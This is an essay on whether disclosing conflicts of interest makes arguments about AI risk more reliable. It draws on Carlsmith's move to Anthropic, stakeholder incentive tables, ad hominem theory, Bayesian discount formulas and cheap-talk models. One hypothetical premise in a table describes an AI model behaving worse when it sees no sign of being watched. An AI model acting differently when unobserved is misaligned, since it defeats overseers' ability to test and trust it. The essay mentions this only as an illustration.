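# Declaring bias in risk analysis: whether disclosed incentives make arguments about AI more reliable

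## What declaring a bias means and what it is supposed to do

Declaring a bias means telling an audience how one would gain or lose from being believed. Medical journals, financial regulators and economics journals have rules about it, and people who write about the risks of AI often do it voluntarily. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, did so in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He also told readers that he already owned stocks that rise and fall with the AI industry, and that holding equity in Anthropic (shares or share options) carried some "risk of distorting incentives".

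A reader could trust Carlsmith more because he was candid, or less because he has money at stake. It is not obvious which response leads to better beliefs about AI.

A speaker has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by what the audience concludes, whether or not this affects their judgement. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine likewise held that a secondary interest (money, promotion, recognition, favours to friends) puts a primary one, such as honest research or a patient's welfare, at risk even if nobody gives in to it. Bias is a systematic difference between what a speaker says and what the evidence supports. Disclosure tells the audience about the interest but does not remove it.

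A conflict of interest and a bias can each occur without the other. An accounting firm that sells consulting to a company whose books it audits has a conflict of interest. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) lists that arrangement among the reasons people have given for the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. But if the books are in order and the firm says so, its report is unbiased despite the conflict. Bias without a conflict of interest can come from what psychologists call anchoring, people's tendency to start from a number they have heard and move too little away from it. Someone who hears the year 2060 before guessing when AI will match human researchers will probably guess too late if the evidence points to an earlier date, but they gain nothing from the error.

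Strictly, then, nobody can declare a bias. Carlsmith can know what he owns, but he cannot tell by introspection how much it affects his judgement. An Anthropic employee who replied to his post was quite sure that equity made almost no difference to their decisions, and thought that friends, a secure high-status job and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings had more influence. Another commenter answered that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence of its absence. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) supports the second commenter, citing medical studies in which physicians reported that financial incentives did not influence them when the incentives did.

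For similar reasons, the National Academies committee wanted rules based on circumstances rather than motives. A professional's work involves many small judgements, and outsiders who tried to work out the motive behind each one would be very intrusive and probably learn little. The committee also answered the plea "judge my decision, not my finances" by arguing that the people a decision affects often cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

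### Three jobs

Rule-makers can ban a conflict of interest, manage it or require people to disclose it, according to Public Citizen's *Presentation to the IOM Committee on Conflict of Interest*. The consumer group told the committee that the modern trend leans heavily toward disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues likewise found that virtually every policy on conflicts includes disclosure, and that some include nothing else. Those who rely on disclosure want it to serve at least one of three purposes.

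One purpose of declaring a bias is to let readers adjust for it. A reader who learns of a writer's interest gives the claim less weight, and the size of that reduction is the discount. To get the discount right, the reader needs some idea of how people with such an interest usually behave.

Disclosure may also restrain the speaker, because someone who knows the audience is watching for a slant may moderate the claim. Loewenstein and colleagues found that some advisers became more restrained after disclosing, but a larger group exaggerated more.

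The last purpose of declaring a bias is to discourage people from acquiring the interest at all, since a person who would have to announce a shareholding may prefer not to have one. Carlsmith's case shows that this effect may be limited. A commenter asked why someone hired to work on Claude's character should feel comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith granted that the concern was real but decided to accept the equity for the time being, citing the donations it might allow and his own security, freedom and family. He said that he might give it up later. The Anthropic employee in the same discussion had thought about irrevocably giving all of theirs away, mainly so that outsiders could see that one employee was free of that particular bias.

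In the research that Loewenstein and colleagues summarise, any benefit from other public disclosures, such as health and safety warnings, is generally more likely to come from changes in the behaviour of those who must disclose than from changes in the audience. This may not apply to commentary on AI. A manufacturer can remove a harmful ingredient from a product, and a commentator can sell shares, but a commentator cannot easily give up a career or a circle of friends.

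### Speaker accuracy and reader accuracy

Disclosure can improve speaker accuracy (how close what is said comes to the truth) while worsening reader accuracy (how close the audience's beliefs are to the truth after hearing it), or the reverse.

Suppose the true probability of some accident is 10%. A speaker who benefits from alarm says 14%, and readers who don't know about this interest believe it, so both are off by 4 points. If the speaker instead declares the interest, expects readers to discount the estimate and says 20% to compensate, readers might subtract 9 points and arrive at 11%. They are then off by only 1 point, although the speaker is off by 10. But if declaring the interest makes the speaker careful enough to say exactly 10%, and readers still subtract 5 points, they end up at 5%, further from the truth than they were without the declaration.

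Let *t* be the truth, *m* the speaker's message and *d* the reader's discount. The speaker's bias is *m* − *t* and the reader's error is *m* − *d* − *t*, so the reader is right only if the discount equals the bias. Disclosure may change both *m* and *d*, but not necessarily by the same amount.

For this reason, a fall in trust is poor evidence that disclosure has worked. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people playing patients listened to a recording of a doctor recommending one of two treatments. Some also heard the doctor say that he would earn money from the treatment he recommended. Those people trusted him less, although the advice was identical and they could not tell whether it was good. Their lower trust helped them only if the advice was bad. The National Academies committee counted public confidence as a separate purpose of conflict-of-interest rules, and it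 too can rise or fall without any change in either kind of accuracy.

### Who has an interest in the AI debate

Almost everyone who speaks in public about AI risk has a stake in the answer. The table lists plausible incentives in each direction. They follow from each group's position and are not findings about how its members behave.

| Speaker | What is at stake | Pull towards more alarm | Pull towards less alarm |
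|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Shares, investment, influence over future rules | A warning advertises a powerful product, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more | Alarm can bring rules, lost customers or a forced halt |
| Employees with equity | Shares, salary, the regard of colleagues | Danger makes safety work at the company look more important | Slowing down may lower the value of the shares |
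| Investors | Value of their holdings | Warnings may favour the firm they have backed | A slowdown hurts the whole sector |
| Safety non-profits and their funders | Grants, influence, past commitments | Money and attention follow concern | Donors may hold AI shares, and criticism may cost access to companies |
| Evaluators (outside organisations that test models) | Access, contracts, standing | Concern raises demand for testing | A company can choose a milder evaluator |
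| Rival firms | Market share | Alarm about a competitor's model | Alarm about the technology they all sell |
| Academic critics | Reputation, grants, attention for their own field | A new danger attracts research money | A record of calling the danger hype |
| Authors | Sales, speaking fees | A frightening book sells | So may a debunking one |
| Journalists | Readers, sources, funding | Dramatic warnings draw readers | Companies may reward friendly coverage with access |
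| Forecasters | A reputation tied to a published date or probability | An earlier forecast of early or severe danger | An earlier forecast of late or slight danger |

Money links several of these groups. An Anthropic employee wrote under Carlsmith's post that the company matches relatively early employees' gifts to charity three to one, on up to half of their equity. Charities that expect such gifts therefore gain when Anthropic's shares rise, even if they own none. Investors may also fund warnings about the industry they invest in. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Jaan Tallinn put money into AI start-ups and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column hostile to Anthropic, claims that an early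 backer of the company, Dustin Moskovitz, helps fund a centre that places AI reporters in newsrooms.

Those who play the danger down have stakes too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, told President Trump that there had been too much alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. David Sacks, who has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, is a venture capitalist and an adviser to the president. Evaluators are in an awkward position when the companies they test can choose who tests them. Conrad Stosz, who works at an evaluation lab that has tested models for several AI companies, told the same reporter that AI companies want to set their own auditing terms and pick who grades them. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the mortgage crisis, because the firms whose bonds they rated could hire and fire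 them.

Many of the stakes in the table are non-financial interests (reputation, career, ideology or personal ties), but rules mostly focus on money. The National Academies committee defended this focus on the grounds that money is easier to measure and regulate, though not necessarily more corrupting. One commenter on Carlsmith's post thought it plausible that having friends and colleagues who all believe something distorts judgement more than equity does, and added that this applies to AI pessimists too.

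### When an interest pulls both ways

Disclosing an interest helps readers correct for it only if they know which way it biases the argument. Even well-informed readers may not know this when a company issues warnings. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to list the risks to investors, which took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One listed risk is that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation. Another, reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, is that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models might do the company "significant reputational harm". By this account, talk of danger and a cautious stance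 can both cost Anthropic money.

Warnings about AI's dangers can also make money for the company that issues them. Harrison Rolfes, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that large companies build a moat against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safe choice. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published proposals for regulating his own industry and promised substantial financial backing for them. Such rules might hurt his company, or they might hurt its rivals more. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that when Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, he conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Whether such warnings are self-serving remains in dispute, and Quartz allowed that one of Amodei's might be both sincere and well timed for marketing. A reader who knows only that a speaker holds Anthropic shares cannot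 tell whether to revise the speaker's estimate of the danger down or up.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one participant suggested that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's own financial interests. Another thought this would work among colleagues, who all know what a slowdown would do to their equity, but not with the public, because outside listeners "struggle to tell what’s actually in the company’s best interests".

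People with opposed interests can also reach the same conclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe shortly before its share sale. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for openly shared AI models, and Beff Jezos of e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress, also signed it. Because the signatories' interests differ, a reader could not apply the same discount for bias to all of them.

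### What a declaration contains

The idea of a conflict of interest began in fiduciary law, which governs people such as trustees who act on behalf of others. Medical journals came to require that authors name their funders. Lawmakers included disclosure requirements in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which responded to Enron and WorldCom, and in the 2010 financial reform bill, which responded to the mortgage crisis. Economics journals followed, and the American Economic Association adopted its disclosure rule in 2012.

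Machine learning was even slower to adopt disclosure. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. About 15 to 20% of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Some of these presumably named a funder, which is a form of disclosure, so the count of three somewhat understates how much was disclosed. But the search could not detect researchers who also worked for a company and omitted that affiliation.

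A typical declaration says that the author owns shares in a named company, has advised it or has taken its money. It tends to omit how large the interest is, which way it might bias the author, when the author acquired it, when it pays out and whether anyone else had control over publication. Carlsmith disclosed more than most. He said that equity might make him less willing to push for things that would harm Anthropic commercially. In a reply, he added that his had not yet vested, so he would get it only if he stayed long enough. He needed Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there but not for his other writing, and he had shown the post to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it.

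Carlsmith gave no amount. One commenter asked for his pay in both jobs, or at least the ratio, and another tried to work it out from job offers and a tax filing that turned out to cover only part of Open Philanthropy's staff. Any figure would soon have been out of date. Anthropic was a private company when Carlsmith wrote. A year later it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading and closer to $1 trillion soon afterwards, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). An exact, current figure still would not tell readers how much to discount his arguments, because even small gifts may influence decisions, according to the research the National Academies committee consulted.

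The evidence has to compare the same speaker, with the same interest, when that interest is declared and when it is not. Does declaring it make the speaker's claims more accurate? Does it make readers' beliefs more accurate? If it does only one of these, what happens to the other?

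## How far a reader should discount an interested speaker

One objection to any discount is that an argument's soundness depends on its premises and logic, not on the speaker's motives. On this view, a reader who wants to know whether AI could destroy humanity's future should assess Carlsmith's reasons without regard to his equity.

According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, logic textbooks typically treat an attack on the speaker as a fallacy of relevance, and call it circumstantial when it attributes the speaker's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. Hitchcock himself denies that there is such a fallacy.

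The philosopher Douglas Walton used "circumstantial" more narrowly. His *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) describes an attack with three premises: someone argues for a conclusion, their own conduct commits them to the opposite, and this inconsistency puts their sincerity in doubt. The critic concludes that the argument has lost some or all of its plausibility. In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers that the parent smokes. The child has a fair point about the parent's sincerity, but it doesn't weaken the medical evidence. Walton gives critics several questions for testing such attacks. The two that matter most for disclosure are whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic is concluding only that this credibility is open to question or that the claim is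 false.

In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) call pointing to someone's shares or employer a bias attack. The complaint is that the speaker's views fit their interests too well. This is nearly the reverse of a circumstantial attack, in which a critic objects that the speaker's actions don't fit their views. Carlsmith is open to both. He thinks AI may destroy humanity's future but went to work for a company that builds it, which looks inconsistent. He also took equity in that company, which gives him a reason to go easy on it.

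Krabbe and Walton illustrate this bind with Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company and is discussing acid rain with Bob. If she argues that the problem is exaggerated, Bob can point to her board seat, and if she argues that it is serious, he can ask why she works for a firm that contributes to it. Krabbe and Walton think pointing to the board seat is a good contribution to the discussion, especially if Wilma had not disclosed it, but that doing so only shifts a burden onto her, which she must have some way to meet. She might cite a recent investigation by an independent agency. If Bob can read the investigation himself, he no longer has to rely on Wilma.

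### When the reader can do the sum

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, defended the objection in a 1941 essay, excerpted at length by Futility Closet (2023). In his example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking the sum, not by studying his psychology. Asking what led him astray is useful only if the sum turns out to be wrong. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and skipping to an explanation of how they became so silly. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes the essay's further point that Bulverists claim the other side's beliefs have mere causes while their own have reasons. Both sides in the AI debate can do this, by attributing every warning to marketing or a doomsday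 temperament, or every reassurance to share options.

Lewis's example works because anyone with the man's papers can repeat the calculation. If he is asking for a loan and won't show his bank statements, his wish to seem rich becomes relevant.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, gave the objection a probabilistic form in a post of December 2007, which readers later revisited in *Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener with nothing else to go on should believe the geologist. But if each then presents a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good, the geologist's fame adds very little. It was a sign that good evidence probably existed, and the listener now has the evidence. Yudkowsky drew this as a causal chain in which the truth of a claim tends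 to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments produce expert belief. Once the listener knows the argument, learning what the expert believes changes nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

If credentials stop mattering in this way, interests should too. But Yudkowsky required that the listener be able to follow the technical steps and that the argument contain everything that persuaded the expert. He also granted that authority always keeps a little weight in practice, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence and may judge a step by intuitions that took thirty years to acquire.

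The chain also breaks if a speaker's interest affects which arguments reach the reader. A roll of two dice, an example Yudkowsky used for another purpose, shows why. Knowing the number on one die doesn't help you predict the other, but once someone reveals that they add up to 7, each number determines the other. Similarly, whether a speaker owns shares may be unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. But once a reader has seen an impressive argument, it has two possible explanations. Either the claim is true, or the speaker searched hard for anything that would support it. Learning that the speaker had a strong reason to search makes the second explanation more likely and so weakens the case for the first.

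A speaker's omissions cannot undermine a mathematical proof, because valid steps from true premises hold regardless of what was left out. Arguments about AI risk are seldom proofs. They depend on weighing evidence, so one omitted fact can change the conclusion. In a "fast take-off", for example, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that very high confidence in this scenario would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because proponents of the idea had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When other people published arguments for a slow take-off, a number of readers shifted towards that view. Even if everyone involved was sincere, a reader who checked every step on the page in 2005 could still have ended up too confident.

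### An AI risk argument, premise by premise

A reader therefore needs to sort an argument's premises before discounting any of them. The following is a simplified version of how an employee of an AI company might argue that there is a serious risk of people losing control of AI systems.

| Premise | Can an outsider check it? | Does the speaker's interest matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision | Yes, from their products and public plans | No |
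| 2. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to whoever scores it, so a system could score well while pursuing something else | Yes, by following the reasoning | Not to whether this is possible; perhaps to how likely it is |
| 3. In unpublished tests, the company's newest model behaved worse when it had no sign that anyone was watching | No, the data are private | Yes |
| 4. The company's researchers know of no reliable way to detect this | No, this is testimony | Yes |
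| 5. Later models will improve too quickly for people to fix the problem in time | In part: a reader can check past trends, but may not know what the speaker left out | Yes, through the choice of evidence |

The speaker's shares are no reason to doubt premises 1 and 2, but the soundness of those premises doesn't support premise 3, which rests entirely on the word of someone inside the company. The same applies when a speaker argues that the danger is small. If premise 3 instead reported that the model behaved equally well whether or not anyone was watching, an outsider would be no more able to check it.

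The company could let readers partly check premise 3 by publishing transcripts of the tests, but it would still choose which transcripts to publish. Letting an outside evaluator choose and repeat the tests would help more, although readers would then be relying on the evaluator, who may have interests too.

Judging the premises separately may be harder than it sounds. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that people's biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even when they recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who learns about the shares might then trust both premise 2 and premise 3 less, despite knowing that the reasoning in premise 2 does not depend on who wrote it.

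### Putting a number on the discount

For the premises that a reader must take on trust, the discount needs a size. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, use a formula that could supply one. They built it on earlier work, including a 2005 paper by the medical researcher John Ioannidis, in order to interpret a survey of how readers respond to conflicts of interest. The formula gives the probability that a claim is true after a study has reported that it is. It has four inputs:

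- *π* is the prior, meaning the probability that the claim was true before anyone did the study.
- *β* is the chance that the study misses an effect that is real, so 1 − *β* is its power, the chance that it finds one.
- *α* is the false-positive rate, or how often an unbiased study finds an effect that is not there.
- *u* is the bias. It works as the share of results that should have come out negative but that a conflicted researcher reports as positive.

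If the researcher has no conflict of interest, the probability that a reported finding is true is

*p* = (1 − *β*)*π* / [(1 − *β*)*π* + *α*(1 − *π*)]

and if the researcher has one, it is

*q* = [(1 − *β*)*π* + *βπu*] / [(1 − *β*)*π* + *βπu* + (*α* + (1 − *α*)*u*)(1 − *π*)]

In both formulas the top line counts true claims that researchers report as true, and the bottom line counts everything they report as true.

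If researchers test 1,000 claims and the prior is 0.3, 300 of the claims are true and 700 are false. With power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, unconflicted researchers find 240 of the true claims, miss 60, and wrongly report 35 of the false ones. Of their 275 findings, 240 are true, so *p* is 87%. Conflicted researchers with a bias of 0.3 start with the same results but turn 30% of the negative ones into positives. That adds 18 of the 60 missed true claims and about 200 of the 665 rejected false ones. Of their roughly 492 findings, 258 are true, so *q* is 52%.

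Suppose that 40% of all reported findings come from conflicted researchers and that readers can't tell which ones. The best they can do is give every finding the average probability of being true, which is 0.4 × 52% + 0.6 × 87%, or 73%. Their confidence is then 21 percentage points too high for the conflicted findings and 14 points too low for the others. The average squared error across all the findings is about 0.029.

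Disclosure lets readers separate conflicted findings from unconflicted ones. Readers who respond correctly give the conflicted findings a 52% chance of being true and the unconflicted findings 87%, which eliminates the error of trusting both groups equally. Their Brier score, which measures how far probability forecasts fall from actual outcomes (lower is better), improves from 0.196 to 0.166. About two-fifths of that gain comes from trusting the unconflicted findings more.

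Readers may discount conflicted findings too heavily, however. If they raise their confidence in unconflicted findings to 87% but lower it below about 25% for conflicted ones, their average error is larger than it would be without disclosure. Because the prior was 30%, falling that low means treating a conflicted researcher's report that a claim is true as evidence that it is false. Readers who ignored every conflicted finding would stay at 30% and still be better off with disclosure.

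Readers have less room for error if they mark down the conflicted findings without marking up the rest. If they keep the unconflicted findings at 73%, disclosure leaves readers worse off once they put the conflicted ones below 31%. Even ignoring the conflicted findings is then slightly too harsh.

The threshold also depends heavily on the actual size of the bias. If *λ* is the share of reported findings that are conflicted, and readers judge the unconflicted ones correctly, their estimate for the conflicted ones can fall below *q* by up to (*p* − *q*)√(1 − *λ*) before they would have been better off without disclosure. The next table varies only *u* and keeps the earlier values for the other inputs.

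| Bias *u* | Conflicted finding is true | Belief in every finding without disclosure | Squared error that disclosure can remove | Disclosure does harm if readers put conflicted findings below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% | 84% | 0.002 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 81% | 0.007 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 73% | 0.029 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 68% | 0.056 | 1% |

Disclosure can help readers most when bias is severe. When bias is mild, they can most easily cancel its benefit by discounting too much. Declaring an interest that hardly affects what people say may do more harm than not declaring it, if readers respond by cutting their confidence in a claim from the 78% it deserves to 50%.

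These inputs are all illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured *u* for claims about AI risk. Measuring it would be hard because it would require claims that someone had confirmed or refuted without relying on the speakers, and many disputed claims about AI concern events that have not happened. The formula also assumes that readers know which conclusion a speaker's interest favors. Readers often don't know this when a company's warnings might either attract customers or bring in rules that hurt it.

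The same arithmetic applies to statements against interest, which are claims that would harm the speaker if people believed them. In this example, such a statement is a negative result reported by a conflicted researcher. Unconflicted researchers report 725 negatives, and the claim is true in 60 of those cases, or 8%. Conflicted researchers suppress 30% of their negatives whether the claim is true or false, so the claim is still true in 8% of the negatives they report. A finding against the speaker's interest therefore deserves the same credence as the same finding from a disinterested researcher. The discussion of Carlsmith's post suggested that a warning gains credibility when it runs against the speaker's financial interest, but this is true only in comparison with a self-serving claim by the same person.

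### When weak evidence should move a reader the other way

In this formula, even extreme bias cannot lower a sensible reader's belief below the prior. If *u* is 1, conflicted researchers report every result as positive, so their reports carry no information and *q* equals the prior. But the formula leaves out the speaker's choice of what to show, which can give readers good reason to become more doubtful.

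If a prosecutor's only witness offers only circumstantial evidence that, by itself, points slightly towards guilt, a juror may think that a prosecutor with anything better would have used it, and so become more inclined to acquit. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) explain it in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* with a model of a speaker who chooses evidence and a listener who reasons about that choice.

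In the general version, the speaker cares about informing the listener and also about persuading them. If the speaker can show only true items, and each is equally informative, the rule for choosing among them becomes

S(*e* | *w*) ∝ L₀(*g* | *e*)^*b*

Here *e* is an item of evidence the speaker has when the world is in state *w*, and *g* is the conclusion the speaker wants to promote. L₀(*g* | *e*) is how strongly a naive listener, who takes *e* at face value, would believe *g*. The exponent *b* is the strength of the speaker's motive to persuade. If *b* is zero, the speaker picks an item at random, and as *b* grows, the speaker becomes increasingly certain to pick the one that best supports *g*. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to".

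A listener who knows about the motive applies Bayes' rule:

L(*w* | *e*) ∝ S(*e* | *w*) × P(*w*)

For each possible state of the world, the listener estimates how likely the speaker would have been to show this item, then multiplies that by how likely the state was to begin with.

For example, someone who wants the public to think an AI system is dangerous might have two independent test results and publish only one. Readers initially see a 50% chance that the system is dangerous, and each test has three possible results.

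| Test result | Chance if the system is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Face-value belief that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Mildly worrying | 35% | 30% | 54% |
| Reassuring | 25% | 60% | 29% |

Suppose the published result is mildly worrying. Readers who think the speaker chose it at random should raise their estimate that the system is dangerous slightly, to 54%. If the speaker always publishes the more alarming result, a mildly worrying one appears only when neither test was alarming and at least one was mildly worrying. The chance of that is 0.6² − 0.25², or about 0.30, if the system is dangerous, and 0.9² − 0.6², or 0.45, if it is safe. Readers should then lower their estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. With a weaker motive, such as *b* = 2, it should be 47%.

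The more evidence the speaker had to choose from, the less a weak item supports their case. If the speaker always picked the most alarming of five results, the same mildly worrying one should lower readers' estimate to 13%. This applies equally to reassurance. If a company has run dozens of safety tests and publishes one faintly comforting result, readers who know what it wants them to believe may reasonably become more worried.

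Barnett and colleagues tested whether people reason like this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge had to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, had an average length above or below 5 inches. Two contestants could each reveal one stick. The judge knew that one contestant would earn money if the judge said longer and the other if the judge said shorter. Participants first looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show, then acted as the judge.

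Of the 723 participants who passed the checks, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these participants saw a weak stick, an inch to the contestant's side of the midpoint, their ratings moved against that contestant, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Participants who had not expected the strongest stick first averaged 50.1.

Those who became less confident that the average was above 5 inches were right to do so and, if anything, moved too little. If every length is equally likely and a contestant always shows the longest stick, then when that stick is 6 inches, the chance that the average is above 5 inches is less than 5%.

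The experiment is weaker evidence about *why* people's judgements shifted. Barnett and colleagues measured what participants expected of the contestants but did not assign those expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their model also fitted the judgements only slightly better than a rival model in which people mark a claim down whenever the evidence falls short of some minimum, without considering the speaker. The models' scores differed by about 3 points, and each score had a standard error of more than 9.

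To apply this inference to a real speaker, a reader must know that the speaker could have shown stronger evidence if they had it. In the Stick Contest this was certain. In the AI debate, an employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a researcher may keep back details that would help someone build a weapon. Carlsmith needed Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, so a weak public case from him about Claude would not show that he had no stronger one. Barnett and colleagues also note that speakers who want to seem neutral may avoid their strongest argument. A reader who expected the strongest argument would then wrongly conclude that the speaker had nothing better.

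## What theory predicts when speakers know their interests are disclosed

So far we have assumed that speakers behave the same way whether or not readers know about their interest. But speakers who have declared an interest can expect readers to discount their claims, and may change what they say in response. Game theorists study this by looking for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither the speaker nor the reader would gain by changing theirs alone.

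Much of the theory concerns cheap talk, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the reader can't verify. An employee's assurance that a company's private safety tests went well is cheap talk, but transcripts of the tests would not be.

### The cheap-talk model

Crawford and Sobel built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The simple version used here comes from Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024). An expert knows a number *t* between 0 and 1, such as how dangerous an AI system is. The reader knows only that every value is equally likely. The expert sends a message, and the reader then picks an action *a* between 0 and 1, such as how much caution to take. The reader wants *a* to match *t* and loses (*a* − *t*)². The expert wants a higher action, *t* + *b*, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Economists call *b* the expert's bias, but "gap"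 is a safer word here because *b* describes what the expert wants, not what the expert says. The reader knows *b*, which makes this a model of full disclosure.

Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the reader believes any number the expert gives. An expert who knows that the danger is 0.4 will say 0.5. A reader who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the expert will say 0.6, and the reader will need to subtract 0.2. Whatever the reader subtracts, the expert will add 0.1 more, so the expert's exact number cannot give the reader precise information about the danger.

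Vague messages can still carry some. Suppose the expert says "low" when *t* is below a cutoff *x* and "high" when it is above. A reader who hears "low" acts at the middle of the lower range, *x*/2, and one who hears "high" acts at (1 + *x*)/2. An expert exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages, so the action this expert wants, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

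*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a gap of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the reader acts at 0.15 after hearing "low" or at 0.65 after hearing "high". An expert who knows that the danger is 0.25 would like the reader to act at 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the expert truthfully says "low". The expert would exaggerate a little if they could, but saying "high" would exaggerate too much.

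Smaller gaps allow more messages. Each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so a gap of 0.05 allows three messages and a gap of 0.01 allows seven. The ranges are shortest at the bottom, so an expert who wants to cause alarm can be most precise when admitting that the danger is low. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the scale into ranges like this. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, leaving the theorem intact.

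Once the gap reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero and communication stops. An expert who knows there is no danger then wants the reader to act at 0.25. The reader acts at 0 if told the truth and at 0.5 if told nothing, and these are equally far from what the expert wants. With any larger gap, even this expert prefers an uninformed reader. No expert will honestly report low danger, so the reader ignores the message and acts at 0.5. The reader's expected squared error is then 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.031 when the gap is 0.1.

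In this model, the reader applies the right discount and is correct on average, but no discount can recover the detail that the expert left out. This missing detail hurts the expert too, because their expected loss equals the reader's plus *b*². Both would be better off if the expert could credibly promise to tell the truth.

### How hiding the interest can help

If full disclosure can end communication, concealment might restore some of it. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) compared a rule that forces the expert to reveal the gap between their interests and the reader's with a situation where the reader can learn about that gap only through cheap talk. In many cases, both the expert and the reader did better without the rule.

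Suppose the expert's gap is either +0.3 or −0.3, with equal chance. An expert with a gap of +0.3 wants more caution than the danger warrants, and one with a gap of −0.3 wants less. If the reader knows which gap the expert has, its size is above 1/4 either way, so the reader ignores the message and the error is 0.083.

If the reader doesn't know, "high" and "low" can both mean something. Say the reader acts at 0.66 on hearing "high" and at 0.34 on hearing "low". The halfway point is 0.5, so each expert says "high" when the action they want is above 0.5. For the expert who wants more caution, that happens when *t* is above 0.2. For the one who wants less, *t* must be above 0.8. The reader can now work out the average danger behind a "high" message:

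0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Four-fifths of "high" messages come from the first expert, for whom *t* averages 0.6 when sending one, and one-fifth come from the second, for whom it averages 0.9. The overall average is 0.66, so the reader was right to choose 0.66 after "high" and, by symmetry, 0.34 after "low". The expected squared error falls to 0.058. The expert's expected loss falls even more, from 0.173 to 0.090.

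Hiding the gap works because the reader then reacts less strongly to an admission. Suppose an expert who favors caution knows that the danger is only 0.1 but wants the reader to act at 0.4. A reader who knew the expert's interest would treat a believable "low" as a major concession, conclude that the danger was close to zero, and act on that. The expert would rather leave the reader uninformed at 0.5. When the interest is hidden, the reader assumes that "low" probably came from the other kind of expert and moves only to 0.34. The expert tells the truth because 0.34 is closer to 0.4 than 0.5 is.

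*Noisy talk* describes a related effect in the same model. Random errors in a small share of messages can raise welfare for almost every size of gap between the speaker's and listener's interests.

Hiding the direction helps most when the gap is moderate. The table assumes that both directions are equally likely and that the expert uses only two messages when the direction is hidden.

| Size of gap | Reader's error, direction disclosed | Reader's error, direction hidden |
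|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.058 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At 0.5 each expert always sends the same message, so the reader learns nothing with or without disclosure.

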